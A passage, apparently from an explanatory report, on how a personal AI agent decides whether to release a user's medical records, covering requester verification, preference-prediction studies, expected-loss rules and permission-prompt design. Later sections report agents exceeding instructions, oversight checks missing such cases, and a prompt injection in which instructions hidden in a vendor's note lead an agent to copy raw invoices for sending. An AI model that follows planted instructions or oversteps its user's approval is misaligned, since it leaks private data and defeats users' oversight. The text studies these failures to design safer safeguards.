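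Some checks have improved since these cases. The EDPB's 2023 guidelines on access requests discourage companies from routinely asking for copies of identity cards, and many technology companies now receive police requests through dedicated portals. The EU wallet could eventually give people a trusted way to prove their identity without sending every company a copy of their passport, which is much of what Pavur and Knerr proposed.

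Fraud has become easier too. Generative AI can write thousands of tailored letters and produce a convincing bank statement, so a scanned document is weaker evidence than it was in 2019. A stolen login can also get an impostor through a portal, much as hacked email accounts got impostors past earlier checks. These cases involve human staff and don't show how often an AI agent would make the same mistakes.

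### When nobody can verify the purpose

Suppose the insurer has proved its identity and role, and says it needs the surgeon's notes to settle the claim. Maria's agent cannot tell whether the pricing department will read them too. The agent can call the insurer back, require a commitment to use the notes only for the claim, release less information, or refuse. It can also combine some of these.

A callback should use contact details from Maria's insurance card or an official register, never from the request itself. The agent can ask whether the claim exists and whether the claims department wants these documents. A phone call to the police station might have exposed many of the forged emergency requests, because the hackers controlled the officer's email but probably not the station's phone. Organizations rarely check by phone; in the studies that *SoK* reviews, only 1% to 5% called the person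 whose data was at stake. A callback can confirm that the stated purpose is real, but it can't rule out that the insurer has other purposes.

The agent can therefore require the insurer to sign a commitment to use the notes only for this claim, keep them from other departments and delete them by a certain date. The commitment's value depends on what Maria could do if the insurer broke it. An insurer has a regulator and money to pay damages, so it has a reason to keep its word. A similar promise from Ana would be almost worthless, because Maria would probably never learn that Ana had broken it.

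The agent can decide how much to release by considering what would happen if the stated purpose were false. The pricing department would learn little from a bill for knee surgery that the insurer doesn't already know. It could learn a lot from the depression records, so the agent should withhold them however plausible the explanation is. If the insurer needs only one fact from the surgeon's notes, such as the date of the operation, the agent could ask Maria whether to supply that alone.

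The agent should refuse when it can't verify the requester and even a small release could cause harm. The refusal itself shouldn't reveal anything private. In Pavur and Knerr's study, about two-thirds of the organizations that replied, including dating sites, revealed whether Knerr had used their services. If the agent told Ana that Maria's hospital records were private, a stranger would learn that Maria had been in the hospital. The agent could instead say that it doesn't answer questions about Maria but will pass on a message.

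The agent should still make these checks when a requester claims an emergency. If Maria were unconscious, a doctor treating her could contact the hospital directly, and the hospital could release what the doctor needed without her consent. The agent can direct an urgent medical request to the hospital and alert Maria or her chosen emergency contact.

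## Predicting the user's answer from instructions and past choices

Once Maria's agent has established who is asking and why, it needs to know how she would answer. Her instructions settle some requests. For the others, the agent has to predict her answer from what she has said about her privacy and from her past choices.

### Earlier privacy assistants

The first systems matched rules instead of making predictions. In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium completed the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a format for websites to describe their data practices. A browser could compare a site's description with preferences the user had set and warn her or block cookies if the two conflicted. Most websites never adopted P3P, and the Consortium declared it obsolete in 2018.

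*Safeguard Privacy for Minimal Data Collection with Trustworthy Autonomous Agents* (Xu, Dennis and Mustafa, 2024) describes a more recent agent that also follows explicit rules. Each rule names the requesters it covers, a condition, an action such as approving or declining, and any data that would be risky in combination. For example, the agent can decline to give an app the user's daily expenses if the app is also asking for her name and monthly income. Xu and colleagues use formal verification, a method of mathematical proof, to check that the agent always follows its rules. A predictor has no such guarantee, but the rules cover only the situations somebody foresaw.

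Researchers turned to prediction because smartphone owners had to answer so many permission requests. As Flemings and colleagues recount, early assistants grouped people with similar preferences into profiles and used a person's profile to help choose their settings. Later assistants also took into account the circumstances of a request, such as which app made it and on what kind of device.

These assistants did not transfer well to new kinds of data. A phone has a short, fixed list of permissions, so an assistant could learn a pattern for each one from many people's choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues point out that notable earlier assistants handled only 15 broad types of data, while their own study of AI agents involved 142. They add that a conventional model would need retraining to handle a new type. A language model can make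 a reasonable guess about how sensitive a "report of a knee scan" is, even if nobody has trained it on that label.

### Predicting from a written statement

A short description of her preferences is the easiest thing for Maria to provide. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested how well language models can use one. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Huawei, asked 307 smartphone users in the US and UK to imagine setting up a permission assistant. Each participant produced a "privacy statement" by answering four questions on topics such as which information they considered sensitive and whom they trusted. This took a median of about eight minutes. A statement could contain general principles or specific rules, such as "I share location only for the purpose of navigation."

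The participants then made 14,682 decisions about whether well-known apps could use their camera, contacts, location and so on. Language models decided the same requests, first without the participant's statement and then with it.

Without the statements, the six models tested matched the majority's decision on 75% to 86% of the tasks, but they matched individual participants' decisions much less often. GPT-4o, which the researchers studied most closely, matched 66.5% of individual decisions without the statements and 70.4% with them.

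The average gain was four percentage points, but it varied widely between people. Giving a model the participant's statement raised its agreement with some participants by as much as 55 points and lowered it with others by as much as 33. With the statements, GPT-4o's agreement with individual participants ranged from 22% to 100%, and another model's was as low as 17%.

Groschupp and colleagues looked at the ten people who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained had usually stated a firm policy, such as granting every permission an app wants, and followed it. Those who lost had often contradicted their own statements, or had written a balanced statement and made mixed decisions. Longer statements helped only slightly. So a statement from Maria would help most if she had strong, consistent views, and least if her answer usually depended on the details.

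The participants also granted too much. Six of the tasks described requests with no apparent benefit or no connection to what the app was doing, such as Instagram requesting camera access after the user likes a post. Participants allowed 45% of these requests, perhaps because they trusted well-known apps. An agent that predicted these choices perfectly, or a model trained on them, would repeat the participants' mistakes.

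After making their decisions, participants saw some of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons. In 611 cases, the model's decision about whether to grant access differed from the participant's original one. Participants now sided with the model in 48.6% of these cases, rejected its decision in 42.1% and were unsure about the rest. They were much more willing to accept a stricter decision than a looser one, siding with the model 60% of the time when it had denied a request they had allowed, but only 27% of the time when it had allowed a request they had denied.

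### Learning from past choices and similar people

Wu and colleagues used past choices as their main evidence. They asked 205 participants to train an imaginary assistant that needed personal data for tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it.

Their predictor combines two methods:

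1. **In-context learning.** A language model receives the person's earlier decisions as examples in its prompt, along with their age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. It infers a pattern from these without any retraining.
2. **Collaborative filtering.** A second program finds people who have made similar choices and uses their answers to predict the missing ones, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked. The system adds this program's most confident predictions to the language model's prompt.

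The combination predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. In-context learning alone reached 84.4%, so information about similar people added little to overall accuracy. It was more useful for preventing wrong approvals. The language model alone would have approved 17.9% of the requests that participants refused, and the combined system reduced this to 15.2%.

A person's own history made a much larger difference:

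| Earlier tasks the predictor could use | Accuracy | Share of refused requests it would wrongly approve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The first one to four tasks improved accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. One task could supply several decisions. Booking a trip, for example, might require a name, a passport and a payment card.

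The accuracy figure for no history is weaker than it looks, because participants approved about 69% of the requests in this test and a program that approved everything would have been right equally often. That program would also have released everything people wanted to withhold, so Maria should care more about the last column than about accuracy.

The test also left out many difficult cases. It counted only the "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of participants' choices on average. In the rest, participants asked the assistant to check with them next time, which suggests they were less sure.

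Wu and colleagues report 94.4% accuracy for confident predictions, which covered 25.9% of the requests. The system made no prediction for the rest, so at that setting Maria would still have to answer about three requests in four herself.

Accuracy varied between people here too. The system was right every time for 12.7% of participants, but only 49% of the time for one person who was willing to share health and travel data but not financial or social data, because examples from one area misled the model about the other. The system was also less accurate on data that people disagreed about. It predicted every decision about fitness goals correctly, but only 59% of those about payment details.

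Past choices don't always help this much. When Groschupp and colleagues added eight randomly chosen decisions to each participant's statement, agreement fell by about one point. The model wrongly approved fewer requests but wrongly refused more. Eight arbitrary examples may be of little use in predicting the answer to a new request, especially if they involve different apps and permissions.

### How ARIEL reasons from earlier decisions

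A language model that looks for patterns in Maria's choices may find one that isn't there. If she has shared her contacts with her parents and close friends, it may predict that she would share them with her housemates too. Flemings and colleagues designed ARIEL (Agentic Reasoning with Individualized Entailment Logic) to limit such errors. ARIEL uses a language model to organize the information, but a simple rule determines whether an earlier decision settles the new request.

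ARIEL describes each request with the five parameters of contextual integrity. The data subject is always the user, so the language model creates scales for the other four. Higher levels are always riskier:

| Field | Level 1 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Least sensitive | More sensitive |
| Sender | Most authority to send the data | Less authority |
| Recipient | Most trusted | Less trusted |
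| Transmission principle | Strongest safeguards and most relevant purpose | Weaker safeguards, less relevant purpose |

The scales differ from user to user. If a user approves a request from her parents but refuses the same request from friends, the model infers that she trusts her parents more. Where her decisions don't establish an order, the model relies on its general knowledge.

When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier requests that differ from it in at most one field, so that it doesn't compare unrelated situations. For example, a bank's request for a Social Security number to open an account is little help in deciding a tax office's request for one for a tax return, because both the recipient and the purpose differ.

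For each earlier request that differs in one field, let $\ell'$ be that field's level in the earlier request and $\ell$ its level in the new one. ARIEL then applies two rules:

- If the user approved the earlier request and $\ell \le \ell'$, ARIEL counts a vote to approve.
- If the user refused the earlier request and $\ell' \le \ell$, ARIEL counts a vote to refuse.

If a user approved a request, ARIEL infers that they would also approve a safer one, and if they refused a request, that they would also refuse a riskier one. It follows the majority of these votes. If there are no votes or there is a tie, it refers the request to the user.

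Flemings and colleagues illustrate this with a user who once let a bank have her full Social Security number to open a checking account. The bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose. If her scale puts the partial number at level 3 and the full number at level 5, her earlier approval covers the new request, because only the data type has changed and $3 \le 5$.

The result depends on both the earlier answer and the direction of the change:

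| Earlier decision | New request | ARIEL's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the full number | Partial number | Approve |
| Refused the full number | Partial number | Ask the user |
| Approved the partial number | Full number | Ask the user |
| Refused the partial number | Full number | Refuse |

In the middle two rows, the agent can't tell from the earlier decision how the user would answer the new request. A user who refuses to give her full number might still be willing to give its last four digits.

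The example works only if the scale puts the two numbers on different levels. Because the rules use "less than or equal to," ARIEL treats data on the same level as interchangeable. Flemings and colleagues show a six-level scale for one smart-home user, with "Highly sensitive health and medical data" as the top level. If Maria had the same scale, her knee scan and her depression records would both be on the top level. Approving the scan for the insurer's claim would then count in favor of releasing her depression records for the same claim. An agent that handles hospital files would need much finer levels, or a rule that approving one item doesn't justify releasing another on the same level.

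### How much of ARIEL's gain comes from declining to answer

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on survey answers from 500 people about smart-home assistants sharing data and from 302 people about schools and universities sharing students' data. For each person, ARIEL could use 60 earlier decisions to predict 10 others.

The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. For approvals, precision ($P$) is the share of the system's approvals that the user would also approve, and recall ($R$) is the share of the user's approvals that the system finds:

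$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With the three large models in the test, ARIEL scored 84 to 87 out of 100 for approvals and 88 to 94 for refusals. These scores exclude the requests it left undecided, which were about 24% of the smart-home requests and 44% to 47% of the education requests.

The main comparison was with a language model that simply had the user's earlier decisions in its prompt. ARIEL scored higher, but it also skipped many more requests, and a system can improve its score by skipping hard cases. Flemings and colleagues provide the figures needed to separate the two effects, because they also scored plain prompting on only the requests that ARIEL decided. These are the F1 scores for approvals:

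| Data and model | Plain prompting, all requests | Plain prompting, requests ARIEL decided | ARIEL, same requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
| Education, GPT-5 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| Education, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 84.0 |

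With GPT-5 on the education data, the score rises by 10.8 points. Setting aside the undecided requests accounts for 8.0 of these points, and ARIEL's reasoning accounts for the other 2.8. Across the six rows, setting aside undecided requests accounts for 62% to 98% of the gain. On the smart-home data, ARIEL's reasoning barely improves on plain prompting with two of the three models.

The paper's headline result, a 40.6% reduction in error, compares ARIEL's score on 1,603 education requests with a prompted GPT-5's score on 2,961. On the 1,603 requests that both decided, the reduction is about 16%.

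Knowing which requests to set aside is still useful. Plain prompting scored only 59 to 70 on the requests that ARIEL left undecided, so these were harder to predict. Language models were poor at recognizing such requests. When the researchers told GPT-5 that it could answer "undetermined," it did so for only 59 of the 3,020 education requests. ARIEL can also show Maria the earlier decisions behind each answer so that she can check them. However, she has to answer more requests herself because ARIEL leaves some undecided.

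She would have to answer even more at first, when she has made few decisions. When researchers cut the history from 60 decisions to 20 in a test on the smart-home data, ARIEL's score for approvals fell by only 3.4 points, compared with 8.8 for a prompted model that could abstain. But ARIEL decided far fewer requests.

Flemings and colleagues also examined 20 of ARIEL's errors. Ten came from a badly ordered scale, often because a recipient such as "housemate" appeared only once or twice in the user's history. In five, the language model put an item on the wrong level. The other five came from users whose own decisions conflicted. Most errors therefore arose when the language model tried to describe the user's preferences, and few came from the simple rule applied afterward.

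A single scale for each field can also be too simple. A user might mind her parents knowing her income more than her Social Security number, but feel the opposite about a friend. Maria's depression records are much more sensitive when her employer asks for them than when a psychiatrist does.

### General norms and personal preferences

In Flemings and colleagues' tests, general norms were often a poor guide to what individuals would approve. Without any personal information, the three large models scored between 27 and 63 for approvals. Giving them a list of norms from the original surveys helped in some cases and made things worse in others.

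*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) also compared norms with personal history. Its system, NARRIVA, turns a person's past answers into a short written profile. It drafts five profiles, uses each to predict answers the person has already given, and keeps the best. A language model then reviews the errors, and the system repeats the process up to three times. The profiles predicted new answers 6 to 17 percentage points more accurately than general norms did, with up to 87% accuracy on the smart-home data.

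The profiles were about as accurate as the full list of past answers, and up to 20 times shorter. A short profile is useful because Maria could read it and correct any mistakes, such as a line describing her as trusting insurers, before the agent acted on them. But the smart-home profiles drew on more than 100 answers per person, far more than Maria is likely to give when she sets up an agent.

Information about the particular user matters most where reasonable people disagree. Few people in the smart-home survey would let an entertainment app see their thermostat history, and Fawaz and colleagues' system predicted 50 of 54 answers correctly. Opinions were more divided on whether a fitness app should know when people sleep, and the system got 41 of 58 right. Similarly, few people in Maria's position would grant a stranger's request, but they would be more divided about giving an insurer the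 surgeon's notes.

General attitudes are a weak substitute for past decisions. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models facts about 1,000 real people, including their privacy attitudes and their experience with AI, but none of their past data-sharing decisions. The best model matched 40.4% of answers. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this figure isn't comparable with the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions. Adding people's attitudes and experience improved the models' accuracy by only about three points on average. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

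Attitudes alone often predicted choices less well than experience with AI did. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the "privacy paradox," the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. The four models they compared in detail all did worst on questions about medical consultations with AI, which suggests that an agent may also do poorly when deciding about hospital records.

Even so, an agent should not assume that its user has average attitudes to privacy. Without personal information, the models in this study defaulted to typical attitudes and were least accurate for the most privacy-conscious people who had some experience with AI. Adding information about people's attitudes also improved accuracy most for this group. If Maria is unusually private, an agent that relies on general norms will release too much of her data.

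An agent may also know its user's preference and fail to follow it. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tells a hotel about its user's disability to make her stay more comfortable. This is wrong if she has told the agent not to mention it, even though most people might consider it helpful. A fixed check after the model's decision would enforce a clear prohibition more safely than another reminder in the prompt.

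### A user who has said only "be careful with my health data"

Suppose Maria has just installed her agent and told it to be careful with her health data. It has no past decisions to learn from. None of the studies compares all three methods on the same people, but their designs suggest how each method would handle her case.

**A written statement.** A model like the one Groschupp and colleagues tested would combine her statement with its general knowledge. It would probably approve the physiotherapist's request and refuse the stranger's. Its answer to the insurer is harder to predict, because "careful" could mean sending only what the claim needs or sending nothing without her permission. Her statement would probably make the model stricter overall. In the phone study, statements reduced GPT-4o's wrong grants from 16.4% to 10.4% of all decisions, but increased its wrong refusals from 17.2%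 to 19.2%.

**Past choices and similar people.** Wu and colleagues' predictor would treat her sentence as a sign of privacy concern and also use facts such as her age and education. She hasn't made any choices yet, so it couldn't identify people who choose as she does. Without a history of choices, the predictor was less accurate than approving every request, so its guess should not release any part of her hospital file.

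ARIEL would have nothing to compare the three requests with, because her sentence is not a decision about a particular request. It would ask her about all three, which is annoying on the first day but safe if she answers carefully.

Now suppose Maria approves sharing the scan report with her physiotherapist. The first two methods can use this as evidence about her general attitude, and might become more likely to approve the insurer's request. ARIEL would not use it when deciding about the insurer, because the recipient, data and purpose are different. But it might approve sharing the scan report with another physiotherapist it rates as equally trustworthy, which would be a mistake if Maria had approved the first request because she knew that physiotherapist.

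A short interview could help when the agent lacks a history of the user's choices. Flemings and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest set of questions that reveals a user's preferences. The agent could use ARIEL's rules to choose these questions, because under those rules some answers settle several later requests. For example, it could ask whether Maria's physiotherapist may see the surgeon's notes as part of her treatment. A yes would also cover the scan report if it is less sensitive than the notes, and a no would also rule out the depression records if they are more sensitive.

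The agent should ask Maria about realistic requests, such as "May your insurer see the surgeon's notes to settle a claim?", because her answer is a decision it can use. If it asked a general question like "How much do you value your privacy?", it would mostly learn how she likes to describe herself.

### Contradictory and changing preferences

More history doesn't always make Maria easier to predict, because people contradict themselves. One user in the smart-home data refused to share bank details with a finance app when the stated purpose was making transactions, but approved the same request when it gave no purpose. ARIEL treated the request without a purpose as riskier and wrongly predicted a refusal.

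The user may have misread a question, changed their mind or had a reason that the five fields didn't capture. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that a user's inconsistency is hard to distinguish from a system mistake. They suggest that ARIEL could refer conflicting cases to the user instead of taking a vote. This would be better for medical records, since a two-to-one vote means Maria has given conflicting answers, and the agent can ask her why.

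Voting also makes ARIEL slow to adapt when a user changes her mind. Suppose Maria has let four clinics see her scan, then refuses a fifth just after one of the four has a data leak. If a sixth clinic makes the same request and ARIEL rates all six as equally trustworthy, it counts four votes to approve and one to refuse. Her refusal is outvoted, even though it probably reflects her current view best.

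ARIEL cannot detect such changes. Flemings and colleagues propose that it occasionally ask the user to confirm a decision it could have made alone. The agent could also give recent decisions more weight and disregard old ones after events such as a leak, a divorce or a change of insurer. It would need to ask the user before treating an event as a reason to share more.

Researchers know little about how quickly individual preferences change. Fawaz and colleagues found that profiles from one survey could reproduce the overall pattern of answers in another survey a few years later, but less well after nearly a decade. That result concerns whole populations, whereas Maria's preferences could change in a day, for example when she learns that her supposed sister has contacted the hospital.

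### Which answer the agent should try to predict

A model's measured accuracy depends on whether its predictions are compared with users' first choices or with their later judgments. On phone requests that came without a described situation, GPT-4o matched participants' first choices 71% of the time. When Groschupp and colleagues asked for feedback on a sample of the disagreements, participants sided with the model in about 55% of them. Counting the same share of all disagreements as correct raises the success rate to 87%.

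Maria's agent could aim for any of three answers: the one her stated rules require, the one her past choices suggest, or the one she would give if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think.

The user's stated rules have the advantage that she wrote them and can reread them. They also have the strongest legal basis. But rules are often vague, and she may have written them without thinking of a case like this one. For example, the rule "Never share my records with insurers" could leave her paying for physiotherapy that her insurer would have covered.

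Maria's past choices are more specific than her instructions, and they show how she handles actual trade-offs. But she may have made them in a hurry, and people tend to grant too much access. If she once sent an insurer her whole file because she couldn't find the button for selecting documents, the agent should not conclude that she likes sharing whole files.

Maria's considered judgment is the best target because it corrects for both problems, but it is also the hardest to observe. The participants who sided with GPT-4o had just read its reasons, and Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correct decisions from persuasive ones. A model that argued well for releasing data might win agreement too. An agent that treated every agreement as proof that it had decided correctly could gradually persuade Maria to adopt its own preferences, or those of the company that runs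 it.

A fairer test would have Maria decide before seeing the agent's recommendation. The agent could show her who asked, which documents they wanted, what they planned to do with them and what would happen if she refused. It could repeat some cases weeks later to see whether her answers were stable. A few such cases would be better evidence of her considered judgment than many quick approvals.

The agent can use all three kinds of evidence if it gives them different roles. A clear prohibition should override any prediction that Maria would approve. If her past choices or the facts of a case suggest that the prohibition is a mistake, the agent can ask whether she wants to change it. Where her rules don't cover a request, the agent can use her past choices to predict her answer, giving more weight to careful and recent ones. The more harm an error would do, the surer the agent must be before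 acting without asking her.

Under a rule against sharing mental health records, the agent would immediately withhold the depression records from the insurer. If Maria had approved scan reports and bills for earlier claims with the same insurer, the agent could predict that she would approve them again. If she had never decided about surgeon's notes, the agent would have little basis for a prediction and should ask her about only those notes.

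## Choosing to grant, narrow, ask or refuse

By this stage Maria's agent has identified who is asking and what they want, and has estimated how likely she is to approve. It still has to weigh that chance against the harm a mistake could do and the burden of asking her.

### The expected-loss rule

The agent can estimate what each answer would cost Maria on average and choose the cheapest. It needs four numbers:

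- $p$ is the chance that Maria would approve the request.
- $H$ is the harm of a wrong grant.
- $B$ is the benefit she loses through a wrong refusal.
- $c$ is the cost of asking her, mostly in time and attention.

Granting does harm only if Maria would have refused, and refusing costs her something only if she would have approved. Asking costs the same either way. The expected losses are therefore

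$$L_{\text{grant}} = (1-p)H, \qquad L_{\text{refuse}} = pB, \qquad L_{\text{ask}} = c.$$

Suppose the insurer wants the surgeon's notes for a new claim. Maria has approved similar requests before, so the agent sets $p$ at 0.95. The notes mention her depression, so a wrong grant would be serious, and $H$ is 100. A wrong refusal would delay a payment, so $B$ is 5. The unit is the nuisance of one question, so $c$ is 1. The insurer also wants the hospital bill, which contains little it doesn't already know, so $H$ is only 4 for the bill. The other numbers are the same.

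| Answer | Surgeon's notes ($H=100$) | Hospital bill ($H=4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 |
| Refuse | 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 | 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |

The agent should ask about the notes and release the bill, even though Maria is equally likely to approve both.

It could also narrow the request for the notes and give the insurer only the date and type of operation. Say a wrong release of those two facts would do a harm of 5, and the missing pages would cost Maria 0.5 in extra correspondence. The loss is then 0.05 × 5 + 0.5 = 0.75, which beats asking. (This slightly overstates the loss, because Maria misses the other pages only if she would have approved sending them.)

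The numbers can be rough. Granting beats asking when $H$ is less than $c/(1-p)$, which is 20 in this example. To choose between them, the agent only needs to know whether Maria would rather answer twenty questions than suffer this release, not whether the harm is 80 or 100. Refusing beats asking when $p$ is below $c/B$, or 0.2. For the supposed sister's request, $p$ is well below 0.2 if Maria has told her agent that she is an only child.

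The rule is a simple case of an established method in decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to AI agents, so that an agent asks a question only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question has no information value if no answer could change what the agent believes, what it may do or how valuable its actions are. For example, the agent would gain nothing by asking Maria about a document that the hospital has already refused to release.

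### Calibration and prices

The rule requires $p$ to be calibrated, meaning that Maria would approve about 95 of every 100 requests to which the agent assigns 0.95. Overconfidence is dangerous when the harm is large. If the agent estimates $p$ at 0.995 when it is really 0.95, it calculates an expected loss of 0.5 for releasing the surgeon's notes and grants the request, but the true expected loss is 5. Even the most confident predictions in the studies of user preferences were wrong about one time in eighteen, so an agent should rarely be 99% certain that a user would approve the release of a medical record.

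The rule also requires somebody to estimate how serious each harm would be. This is easy enough for a delayed payment but much harder for an insurer's knowledge of old psychiatric treatment, which could affect Maria for decades in ways nobody can foresee. If the agent made up a low estimate, it could justify almost any release.

For such records, a firm limit outside the calculation is safer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automated check that is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Maria could similarly require that only she can release her depression records, whatever her agent calculates.

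### How well people answer

The rule also assumes that a question costs $c$ and brings back the right answer. The evidence on this is discouraging.

Claude Code can ask programmers for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users read the prompts. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they read plans more carefully than routine prompts.

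Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue made testers less likely to reject the command, but most missed the danger even when they were fresh. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

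In the 2025 study behind *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, about 95% of participants let an imaginary assistant share something automatically at least once, and about 90% sometimes shared data that the task didn't need. But the same participants withheld Social Security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that would require one, according to Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*.

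The rule can include such mistakes. Let $e$ be the share of unwanted requests that Maria approves when asked, and $f$ the share of acceptable requests that she turns down. Then

$$L_{\text{ask}} = c + (1-p)\,e\,H + p\,f\,B.$$

If Maria were as inattentive as the coding testers, $e$ would be 0.864. Even if she never turned down a good request, the expected loss from asking about the surgeon's notes would be 1 + 0.05 × 0.864 × 100, or about 5.3, which is more than the expected loss from releasing them without asking. She would presumably be more attentive to an occasional question about her own medical history than the testers were to a stream of commands, but asking her is worse than not asking if she doesn't read the question.

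The burden of asking, $c$, also depends on how often the agent asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, with each question making careless approval of the next one more likely. The $c$ for a trivial question should therefore include the damage it does to later, more important ones. Some users stop answering altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the user's files.

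Asking users fewer questions doesn't guarantee that they make better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed each action individually. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or accessing private information.

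The rules reduced prompts per person from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, by about 20 percentage points. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked about. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The groups differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that Maria gains little from an "ask me" rule if she already knows her answer is no.

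Hasty approvals can also distort the agent's later predictions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeatedly clicking "allow" may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. If the agent counted those clicks as preferences, it would raise its estimate of $p$ and ask even less often.

Agents can also stretch a genuine approval too far. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as covering the action. If Maria approved sharing her surgeon's notes for a claim about her knee, that approval doesn't cover notes from a different operation.

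### What a useful question shows

A good question helps Maria notice what is wrong with a request that looks ordinary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to object.

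Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
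| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the version that organized this information around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, that version reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full history, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

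With these error rates, asking Maria about the surgeon's notes would have an expected loss of about 4.1 with the short description and 2.9 with the best screen, if the loss assigned to her time stayed the same. Either is better than granting or refusing the whole request, but the narrowed grant still has a much lower expected loss.

Hossain and colleagues built the best screen on four principles. It quotes the user's original instruction, identifies the exact action, states the combined consequence in a sentence and links that sentence to the evidence. The facts come from a trusted record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. For Maria, a question along these lines might read:

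> Your insurer wants all six pages of your surgeon's notes for your physiotherapy claim. We confirmed the request by phone. You told us to "be careful with my health data." Page 4 mentions your treatment for depression, which isn't in anything we have sent this insurer. You can't take the notes back once the insurer has read them. Should we send all six pages, only the date and type of operation, or nothing?

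*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from a mistake, so the message warns Maria that she can't take the notes back. It also offers a narrower release, so that she doesn't have to choose between helping the insurer and protecting her history. It makes no recommendation, because the agent means to learn from her answer and a recommendation could influence it. The agent should send the message privately, since a message about depression on a shared family tablet would itself disclose her records.

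The agent should ask the user before it prepares the release. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if she sees the request only at the end, the agent has already collected the sensitive data and filled in the form, so she is merely confirming something that looks finished. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) likewise concludes that users' control over an agent's final action is not enough to prevent leaks.

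### When Maria doesn't reply

Maria's silence shouldn't count as approval, because she may be asleep, in surgery or tired of messages. In the framework of *Proactive Service Agents*, only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change what an agent is authorized to do. Releasing data after 24 hours without a reply would also reward requesters for writing when she was likely to be busy.

The agent also shouldn't treat Maria's silence as a refusal or record it as evidence of what she wants. For a routine claim, it can tell the insurer that the decision is pending, since several protocols support deferred replies, and remind Maria once before the deadline. Meanwhile, it can release anything it was already authorized to release, such as the bill.

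If the deadline passes, the agent should refuse for now and tell the insurer it can ask again. In a similar situation, when its automated check has blocked too many actions and there is no user to consult, Claude Code stops. Refusing by default could do harm if the request were urgent, so Maria should name somebody who can answer for her when she can't.

### Ways to narrow a request

The agent can narrow a request by changing what the insurer receives or how long access lasts:

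| Method | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | The scan report and the bill instead of the whole file | A visible gap can reveal that something is missing |
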